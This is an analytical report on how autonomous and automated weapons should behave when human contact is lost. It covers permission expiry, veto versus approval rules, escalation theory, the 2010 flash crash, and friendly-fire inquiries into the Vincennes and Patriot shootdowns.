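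The most permissive default lets the weapon select new targets. This may be defensible during a missile raid on a ship far out at sea, where almost everything that fits the target description is hostile. Near civilians or friendly forces, a weapon that misidentifies one target may go on to misidentify others, and nobody could stop it. A fail-deadly nuclear system, which strikes because it has lost contact, is the extreme case.

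In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, argues that weapons should generally not engage after completely losing communication. He would allow exceptions for specific situations that commanders have vetted and programmed in advance, within strict limits of time and place. The weapon would also need a fail-safe, such as returning to base or deactivating itself. He cites landmines as a warning because they cannot distinguish a soldier from a child and keep killing long after the war they were laid for.

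### When an approval goes stale

Approval for a single attack can go out of date, just as a captain's standing permission can when an airliner changes course. Ten minutes after the approval is given, the target may have moved, civilians may have arrived or a ceasefire may have begun. If the link is down, nobody can withdraw the approval.

A weapon with good sensors can partly deal with a target that moves. If it loses sight of a truck that can drive at 15 m/s, the truck could be anywhere within 900 metres after a minute, an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. After two minutes the area is about 10 square kilometres, and a larger area is more likely to contain another truck of the same kind.

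Civilians are harder to deal with, because the weapon must detect them and also have instructions for responding. The person who approved the attack may have weighed the target's value against the risk to civilians when the street was empty. If a bus has since stopped there, somebody needs to weigh the attack again. An instruction to abort whenever a person appears near the target is simple and cautious, but the enemy could exploit it by keeping people close to every target.

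A ceasefire may change nothing that a weapon's sensors can detect. The same tank may be in the same field, but attacking it is now a violation, and better sensors cannot solve this problem. When the weapon is out of contact, only a time limit set before launch can stop the attack. If approvals last 20 minutes, the weapon could still strike almost 20 minutes after the ceasefire begins. Negotiators could allow for this by delaying the start of the ceasefire until every outstanding approval has expired, provided each side knows how long its own approvals last.

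The Department of Defense guide recommends time stamps on the data used to select targets and suggests that designers consider a "time of validity" for every safety-significant command. A time stamp lets the weapon calculate how old its information is, and a time of validity sets when it should stop acting on an order. Designers still have to decide how long each limit should be, which depends on the target, since a minute may be too long for a car in a city while an hour may be short enough for a bunker in a desert.

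### Veto or approval

A weapon can be designed to fire unless a supervisor vetoes the attack, or to fire only if a supervisor approves it. As an illustration, suppose the link is down with probability p and a connected supervisor makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

Under "fire unless vetoed", the weapon attacks a wrongly identified target if the link is down, or if the link is up and the supervisor misses the mistake. The probability of this is p + 0.1(1 − p), where p is the probability that the link is down and 0.1 is the probability that the supervisor errs. Under "fire only if approved", the weapon attacks such a target only if the link is up and the supervisor wrongly approves, which has a probability of 0.1(1 − p). For a real threat, the formulas swap and give the probability that the weapon fails to fire, because a lost link then prevents approval under the second rule but doesn't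 stop the weapon from firing under the first.

| Rule | Link down | Wrongly identified target attacked | Real threat unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire unless vetoed | 1% of the time | 11% | 10% |
| Fire unless vetoed | 50% of the time | 55% | 5% |
| Fire only if approved | 1% of the time | 10% | 11% |
| Fire only if approved | 50% of the time | 5% | 55% |

The two rules give almost the same results when the link is good, but when it is bad, one produces mostly wrongful attacks and the other mostly unanswered threats. A link counts as down here whenever a message arrives too late to matter, so delay alone can raise p.

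An enemy who can jam the link can therefore choose which error occurs. If a battery fires unless vetoed, the enemy can jam its link while friendly aircraft pass overhead, so that nobody can stop it from firing on one it has misidentified. If the battery fires only with approval, jamming the link during an attack keeps it from firing. When neighbouring batteries follow different rules, the enemy can jam the one whose error is more useful. High average reliability offers little protection, because a link that works 99% of the time is still down for about seven hours a month, and an enemy can choose when those hours fall.

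Which rule is better depends on how often the weapon misidentifies targets and what each error costs. Let f be the share of supposed threats that are really misidentified, W the cost of a wrongful attack and M the cost of an unanswered threat. Multiply each error's probability by its cost, and subtract the total for the approval rule from the total for the veto rule. The difference is:

p × (fW − (1 − f)M)

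If this difference is positive, the approval rule is better. The supervisor's 10% error rate cancels out, and p affects only the size of the difference, so a worse link makes the choice matter more without changing which rule is better. If one supposed threat in 20 is a misidentification, the veto rule is better unless a wrongful attack is more than 19 times as harmful as an unanswered threat.

The case for the veto rule is strong on a ship under missile attack, because most of the objects flying at it are real missiles and failing to stop one could sink it. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that requiring approval for every interception during a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire. The approval rule is better for a drone that hunts trucks near villages, because missing a truck does little harm. The same ship may also need the approval rule in peacetime,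 when nearly every alarm is false.

The formula assumes that supervisors err equally often under both rules. Automation bias makes that doubtful, because a supervisor who only has to stay silent may let more mistakes through. The formula also assumes that jamming is as likely during a false alarm as during a real attack. If enemies usually jam just before they attack, a sudden loss of contact is evidence of a real threat and strengthens the case for firing. But an enemy who knows a battery treats lost contact this way could jam the link without attacking and wait for the battery to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

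### Withdrawing permission quickly and restoring it slowly

The rules above stay the same for the whole mission. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher and master's student at Georgetown University, proposed a more flexible approach in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Each weapon would have a "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. It would lose permissions as soon as the evidence behind them degrades, and regain them only after the evidence has been good for some time.

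His example is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its datalink drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so the software rightly withdraws permission to engage. Then the link returns briefly, or the munition gets one clean position update. If the software restores permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold, the munition may attack based on a few seconds of good data after a long period of bad data.

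When readings hover around a single threshold, permission can switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Engineers prevent similar problems with hysteresis, which means using different conditions for switching on and switching off. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so it does not react to every small change.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which applies a general theory from control engineering to software agents, explains that a system switching too quickly between modes can become unstable even if every mode is stable. Staying in each mode long enough on average prevents this, and one way to enforce the wait is to require a minimum improvement before each switch. These methods can make a weapon's choice of mode settle, but they don't guarantee that it settles on the right decision.

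Oktenli's procedure has four parts. Designers first define what must be true to permit each action, from navigating to tracking a target to attacking it. They then write separate conditions for losing and regaining each permission. A regained permission depends on the evidence that justified it and lapses if the target track, position estimate or software version changes. Finally, testers check the recovery process by attacking it.

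Oktenli also lists a change in the sensor frame, a single image or reading, among the events that should cancel a permission. A camera may produce dozens of frames a second, so applied literally, this rule would cancel every permission almost at once. Designers would have to specify which changes matter before anyone could build such a system.

Oktenli proposes recording the weapon's permissions throughout an electronic attack. Testers would check whether pulsed jamming, which switches on and off, makes the weapon alternate between having and not having permission to engage. They would also check whether permission ends at the declared point and whether a short interval without interference restores it too early. According to Oktenli, US rules already require tests against electronic attack and in degraded conditions, but they do not make the permission state over time a standard measurement.

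Suppose a jammer transmits for one second in every ten. With a single threshold and no waiting period, the weapon has permission for nine seconds out of ten, and the enemy controls when those seconds fall. If the weapon must instead receive 30 continuous seconds of clean data before permission returns, it never returns. This stops permission from repeatedly switching on and off, but it lets a jammer disarm the weapon by transmitting only a tenth of the time.

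This strengthens an objection that Oktenli anticipates. If jamming narrows a weapon's permissions, an enemy can jam constantly to create a sanctuary where the weapon will not attack. He replies that keeping full permissions does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He wants the weapon to lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It could still navigate, track a target, relay data or move to another position, and it might still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

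The reply works well for scouting, since a drone that tracks a target through jamming is still useful. It is weaker for attack, because a target the weapon may watch but not hit is still safe. Whether targets have a sanctuary depends on which ones the weapon can still attack with its own sensors. Oktenli leaves that choice to each mission and says that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs different recovery conditions from a munition near civilians. For the ship's gun, a 30-second wait could outlast the attack.

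A waiting period also offers little protection against sustained deception. A spoofer that sends a consistent false position for 31 seconds passes a 30-second test. Requiring agreement between different kinds of sensor makes spoofing harder, but physical decoys can fool sensors too. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a system that reports a truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

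Oktenli has tested his own related designs, but so far only in software. In *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (2026), he reports 250 runs of a browser-based drone simulation across five scenarios, which include false satellite signals and loss of radio contact. The software detected a collapse in sensor reliability within 200 milliseconds, measured on the simulation's clock, not on real hardware.

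In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an undated proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Oktenli reports results from 350 simulated runs. Under his design 3.4% of actions were unsafe, compared with 42.3% under a simple on-off threshold. These are his own figures, and he defines an unsafe action as one that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the current permission level. A low rate therefore shows that the simulated vehicle kept within its limits, but not that it would have identified a target correctly. Oktenli proposes 75 physical trials on a small rover whose parts cost $484. At the lowest permission level the design cuts the motors, which stops a rover safely but would crash many kinds of drone.

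### Expiry, boundaries and instructions written before launch

A permission that expires needs only a clock, so it works without a link or satellite navigation, as long as the clock does not depend on satellite time that an enemy could falsify. It also covers changes that the sensors cannot detect, such as a ceasefire, but it stops justified attacks as well as unjustified ones. The US has a related rule that requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within its limits.

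A geographic limit keeps the weapon away from places where mistakes would do the most harm. It depends on accurate position data, so the jamming that cuts the link may also disable the limit, and it does not protect civilians who enter the permitted area. Combining geographic and time limits is safer than relying on either one. A minefield has a boundary but may have no time limit, which is a major reason mines do so much harm after a war. Bell notes that an international protocol addresses this problem and has rules on where armies may lay mines, how they mark them, and mechanisms that make mines deactivate themselves.

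More detailed instructions can cover situations that limits on time and area cannot. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a document that sets out what a system may do when people cannot intervene. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. The military version would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also assign responsibility and specify what the system must record for later review.

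Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would practise in simulation, slowing fast systems such as cyber defences to examine each decision, and speeding up slow ones such as undersea patrols. The directive would also have to cover failures to act. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal the vessel's position.

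Her examples of less controversial uses include rescue robots in mines and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She does not argue that autonomous weapons are generally justified, only that any justified use should have a directive. In her view, a commander who approved one based on misleading or incomplete information could not bear full moral responsibility for the result.

Medical evidence on advance care directives gives reason for caution. Devitt cites findings that the directives are useful in some cases, such as with dementia patients, but often have no link to the outcomes that matter, because circumstances near the end of life change quickly, in ways that plans rarely anticipate. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for, since designers can restrict what they do and they cannot change their minds. But that inflexibility also makes fixed rules a poor fit for circumstances their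 designers did not anticipate.

None of these works reports a trial of an expiring permission, a geographic limit or an advance directive on a real weapon during jamming. The Department of Defense guide describes its recommendations as agreed best practice and says its design advice draws on experience with crewed and uncrewed systems, but it does not compare failure rates with and without the recommended measures. Devitt's directive and Bell's limits are proposals. Militaries may have run trials in secret. Drones and boats have lost contact in real operations, but a single incident seldom shows how a different rule would have performed. A useful trial would expose the same weapon to the same jamming under each rule, and count the wrongful attacks and the real threats it failed to stop.

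## Strategic theory: how a standing permission can widen a conflict

An enemy who knows that a weapon will respond without human approval may decide not to attack at all. The comparison of veto and approval rules left this out because it assumed that the choice of rule doesn't affect whether an enemy attacks. Strategists have studied the effect since the 1950s, mostly in the context of nuclear weapons, and still disagree about whether a guaranteed response prevents wars or creates another way for them to start.

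### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for a guaranteed response in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and a threat that would ruin the country carrying it out is hard to believe. If a country threatens to answer the seizure of an island with a war that would wreck both sides, its rival may expect it to accept the loss once the island is gone. Schelling argued that the country can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. For example, an enemy who sees an army burn the bridge behind it knows that the army cannot retreat and has to expect a fight.

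An automatic response could commit a state to fight, as burning the bridge behind it commits an army. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, suggest that some states may automate nuclear launch, or threaten to, because they expect this to help them coerce opponents.

How certain a response must be to deter an attack depends on the stakes. Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody responds and loses C if somebody does, and let s be the probability of a response. The attacker expects to gain only if (1 − s)G is greater than sC, or s is less than G/(G + C). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, a 20% chance of a response is enough to deter. If the loss is only 5, the chance has to reach about 67%. A guarantee therefore adds most when the response is mild and least when it is catastrophic, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation outweighs most gains. Schelling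 also described threats that leave something to chance, which can deter without a promise of certain retaliation.

A commitment that depends on software is harder for a rival to see than a burnt bridge. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, note that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a checkbox on a screen, and that a government could change the software back minutes after an inspection. They were writing about arms control, but the same difficulty affects commitments. A government could claim automation it doesn't have, or fail to convince its rivals of automation it does have. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a rival's perception of such a system is likely to affect deterrence as much as the system's real abilities.

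Leaders may not want to bind themselves to automatic retaliation. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that they usually prefer to keep control over whether a conflict becomes nuclear. Automatic retaliation would also require identifying the attacker.

### What an alarm is worth

A commitment that nobody can withdraw also commits a country to respond to false alarms. Here is an illustrative warning system. A real attack comes on 1 day in 10,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is:

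(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

In 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the system raises about ten false alarms and one true one. An alarm is real only about 9% of the time, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days. If each alarm triggered automatic retaliation, the system would start a war by mistake about once every thousand days.

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both would raise a false alarm on only one day in a million, and a double alarm would be real about 99% of the time. But waiting for both to agree raises the share of attacks missed from 1% to 2% and uses up part of the decision window.

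Sensors that share a flaw are not independent, and even a small overlap does a lot of damage:

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that have a cause in common | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Altmann and Sauer mention false nuclear alarms caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and by training tapes accidentally loaded into the warning system. Two satellites of the same design could both mistake the sunlight for missiles, and every screen connected to the same computer would show the same tape. A ground radar that detects echoes instead of heat is a better check, provided its data reach the commander by a separate route.

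In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Scharre adds that a telephone call to Washington could not have settled the matter, because a country that had launched its missiles would deny it.

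Petrov considered the number of missiles reported, which a simple alarm leaves out. Suppose that 1 real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. In the illustrative system, the chance that the alarm is real then falls from 9% to about 0.2%. A programmer could write a rule for this, but only by thinking of the case in advance. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

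The 9% figure also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 day in 100, the same alarm is real 91% of the time. The case for permissions that apply only during a crisis is weaker than this suggests, because crises also bring more patrols and nervous manoeuvres. If these make false alarms ten times as common, the 91% falls to 50%. The estimate of 1 in 100 would also come from frightened people, whose fear may depend on what they think the other side fears.

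### Striking first and losing contact

Schelling illustrated what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same way.

A rough calculation shows how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. Suppose a country loses 60 in a war if it strikes first, 100 if its enemy does, and nothing if peace holds. If the country believes the enemy will strike with probability r, its average loss from waiting is 100r, so striking first looks better once r exceeds 60%. If the country protects its forces and has backup communication links, it might lose only 65 when the enemy strikes first. Then r would have to exceed 92% before striking first looked better.

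Giving a weapon permission to fire on warning can raise r for a rival, which must now fear the system's false alarms as well as a deliberate attack. Fragile communication links make this worse. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces early in a war may attack while it can still give orders. It might instead let subordinates or machines act without orders, which gives its rival more to fear. Horowitz expects the growing speed of conventional war to push states in the same direction, because leaders who think they could lose before they have time to reason about nuclear weapons may favour launching on warning or pre-delegation.

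Altmann and Sauer think that drone swarms would strengthen the temptation to strike first, because swarms would be cheap, put no crews at risk and be hard to stop when attacking from many directions. Swarms could also attack the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. An attacker might have little confidence of disarming its enemy this way, but the enemy would still have reason to worry.

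Conventional fighting can produce the same fear without any intention to threaten nuclear forces. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen described how NATO aircraft attacking Soviet air defences might destroy radars that also warned of nuclear attack, and how ships hunting submarines might sink some that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could then see their ability to retaliate shrink, even if NATO was trying only to win a conventional war.

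Standing permissions could widen such a war. Suppose a missile aimed at a naval headquarters destroys an antenna that also carries nuclear orders. The defender's nuclear missile crews have instructions to disperse from their bases if they lose contact, so they do. The attacker's satellites detect the launchers moving. Under the attacker's standing orders, such movement counts as preparation for a launch, and strikes on the launchers are permitted. A conventional attack has become a hunt for nuclear missiles, even though both sides followed rules they could defend.

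Horowitz and colleagues distinguish inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not mean to do. A shot fired under a standing permission fits neither category well, because the weapon fires exactly as programmed but no leader chose that particular shot. The victims may not care whether a leader chose it, and may not believe a claim that none did.

Automatic responses also remove the pause in which leaders can reconsider. The Forge credits slow decisions with leaving room for restraint in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. Both crises stayed limited, so they cannot show how often a pause works. European leaders had about a month in the summer of 1914 and went to war anyway. But a pause at least gives someone the chance to discover that an alarm was false.

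### The flash-war argument

In a "flash war", both sides' automated systems would react to each other faster than anyone could intervene. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a crisis, each with software that must dodge or fire within a fraction of a second. If one swarm mistook the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame and swerved, the other might treat the sudden movement as an attack.

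Testing would probably miss this, because each side can test its own software but not how it behaves against a rival's secret software. Rules that each look sensible can produce absurd results when they interact. Altmann and Sauer cite two booksellers whose pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. One of the sellers eventually noticed, before anyone had bought the book. If one program sets its price 1% below its rival's and the other sets its price 30% above, each round raises the price by nearly 29%, and a $30 book passes $23 million in about 54 rounds.

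A simple formula gives the expected length of such a chain. If each action triggers one more with probability q, the expected number of actions, including the first, is:

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 the chain averages 2 actions, and at q = 0.9 it averages 10. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half an action, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10. A slightly more sensitive trigger therefore does the most harm in systems that already react strongly to each other.

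One side can shorten the chain without the other's agreement. Suppose q is 0.9 for both sides. If the side that acted first then has people stop half of its further responses, its own q falls to 0.45 and the expected chain falls from 10 actions to about 3. But that side would also respond more slowly to a real attack, so its commanders may refuse. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would give machines authority only where events move faster than people can react. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

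The formula counts all actions equally, although ten bursts of jamming may matter less than one missile. It also keeps q constant, although real forces run out of ammunition, which would lower q, and go on higher alert, which would raise it. Nobody has measured q for opposing military systems. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to rivals that both have autonomous weapons, and they treat guns that only shoot down incoming missiles as a different, more predictable kind of system.

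### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets offer a real example of automated systems reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, when bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of bet on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the regulators (Chilton, 2010), values the sale at more than $4 billion.

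According to the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010), the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. With too few ordinary buyers, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. The contract fell by about 5% in four and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost nearly 10% within minutes.

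At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computer paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to CFTC testimony to Congress, this safeguard checks for stop orders that could trigger one another. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, so it is a standing permission. One sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

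Prices then steadied and began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the market recovered while the program was still running. But at 2:45 a second shortage of buyers had begun in individual shares, which the pause did not cover. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later said the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

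Researchers disagree about what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, and concluded that these traders did not cause it. Scharre notes that US authorities later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and thinks several causes probably combined.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, measured something close to q. Their "branching ratio" is the average number of further price changes that each price change directly triggers. Every chain dies out if the ratio is below 1, but a chain may grow without limit if it is above 1. The ratio averaged about 0.72 before the crash and peaked at 0.95. By the formula above, an outside event caused about 4 price changes before the crash and about 20 at the peak.

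On 27 April 2010, after a downgrade of Greece's debt, prices had fallen by a similar amount with no unusual rise in the ratio. The measure therefore seems to distinguish price changes caused by news from those caused by earlier price changes. However, it infers which changes triggered others from how they cluster in time, and it assumes that outside news arrives at a steady rate within each short window, so a sudden burst of outside orders could look like a chain reaction.

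The comparison with war fails in several ways. All trading in the contract went through one exchange, which could stop everybody at once. As Scharre points out, war has no arbiter to call "time out". A country that paused alone might give its enemy a five-second advantage. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a naval agreement on incidents at sea. It would provide a forum for sharing information but could not halt an exchange of fire already under way.

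Falling prices also attract buyers, which limits a crash, whereas a weakened military may attract further attacks. Exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. War is less prone to chain reactions in one respect, because ships and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, while the E-Mini's price changed up to 194 times in one second. Opposing swarms and attacks on computer networks come closest to the market's speed. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify a shock in ways their owners did not intend, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely a flash war is.

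### Whether automation could calm a crisis

Faster detection could give leaders more time. If software recognises a launch two minutes sooner, a president has two more minutes to question the warning. Horowitz thinks this could reduce the pressure to decide hastily. The benefit is lost if commanders use the extra time to fire earlier.

Fewer false alarms might help more than greater speed. In the illustrative warning system, cutting false alarms from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to 91%. But 100,000 days is about 274 years, so nobody could confirm such a rate by watching the system operate. Horowitz also notes that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks.

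He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than it deserves. Later, after disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. He admits that the evidence is too limited to show whether optimists or pessimists are right.

Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less reason it has to automate dangerously. States that feel vulnerable, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, may be more tempted. This fits the earlier calculation, in which protected forces raised the threshold for striking first from 60% to 92%. The prediction also implies that a country may be safer if its enemy's submarines can hide, because sensors that track them, even if they look like a military success, might push the enemy towards launching on warning. Horowitz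 doubts that AI will make such tracking reliable soon, because drones and sensors have trouble communicating and getting power underwater.

Machines may also make individual clashes less dangerous, if leaders react to a lost drone as mildly as the players in Lin-Greenberg's war games did. But commanders may then take more risks. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. According to The Forge, Russian commanders probably expected a mild response because the Reaper had no crew. No fighting between the two countries followed, so the incident gives some support to both arguments.

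The formula for chains can be used to compare the two effects. Suppose q is 0.5 after an attack on a crewed aircraft and 0.3 after an attack on a drone. Using drones then shortens the average chain from 2 actions to about 1.4. But if it also makes such attacks more than 40% more frequent, the total number of hostile actions rises.

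## Accident investigations: air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

Apart from Petrov's, the false alarms considered so far came from invented numbers. Between 1988 and 2024, American and Iranian crews shot down five aircraft, including two airliners, that posed no threat to them. Official inquiries later reconstructed these incidents.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

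The aircraft was flying along a civil air route and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but one sailor reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. US Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty thought he might have left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. Others in the control room called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recorded data show it climbing throughout.

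The ship's link to its commanders worked. Captain Will Rogers told them he meant to fire, waited while the aircraft came closer, and then authorised the launch under rules that let him defend his ship against an apparent attack. He had no contact with the airliner. His crew broadcast warnings and got no answer, and they could not listen to the civil controllers who were talking to the flight.

Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles, had worked as designed. It attributed the mistake to stress and to a crew that expected an attack. This supports SIPRI's account over The Forge's, since the computer had the right altitude and people misread it. But the design made misreading easy, because the screens gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. To find out, somebody had to compare two readings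 in the middle of a gun battle. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile symbol

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

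The descending Tornado met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Most of this chain worked as people had set it up. Programmers had written the criteria to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

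The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use the procedure for flying home without IFF. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, which the missile battery had not loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the code might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

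The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The poor connection may also explain why they never received the unencrypted codes. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

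If the crew had delayed, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The one-minute limit arose because the computer had misclassified the Tornado, which was going to land, as an anti-radiation missile, which would have hit the crew if they had waited.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that the American investigation blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. The British inquiry agreed about the transponder but listed seven other contributory factors, most concerning the Patriot. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. Each country put more weight on the other's equipment, but the investigators shared evidence and their findings do not contradict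 each other on the main facts.

### The order that fired a missile

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The best public account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

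Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. According to Hawley, the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else would have been flying there, and shooting down the wrong object would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but that changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and gained great confidence in it.

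After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This in effect changed the rule from "fire unless vetoed" to "fire only if approved", but it also meant that the same switch both prepared a launcher and approved a shot.

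Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker, and found the F/A-18.

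An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the evidence against the track looked much clearer afterwards. Nobody had decided to shoot at an aircraft, and he doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged one.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get authorisation in time, and that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

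### Hawley on supervising an automatic weapon

Hawley's investigation began when Major General Michael Vane asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. Vane described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody should rely on crews being vigilant at that moment, because people are bad at watching for rare events in a machine that is nearly always right.

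In his account, operators gradually check less as correct results accumulate. Because they seldom work the controls themselves, they lose their skill and their sense of what is happening in the sky. When something odd appears, they have to rebuild that understanding before they can judge whether to intervene, and by then the minute may be over. They also need to know how the software produces its results, so automation can require more training. After 1991 the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

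Patriot's design made this worse because it gave operators few ways to influence an automatic engagement other than stopping it. US policy required "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined the phrase and that in practice it could mean little more than a person sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, such a crew is legally "on the loop" but has little ability to supervise the system.

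Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. An officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The prediction is to his credit, but it also gives him a stake in this explanation. His report does not measure how often supervisors catch a machine's mistakes, which laboratory studies of automation bias are better suited to do. The Army has since added checks before firing and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, according to Hawley, similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

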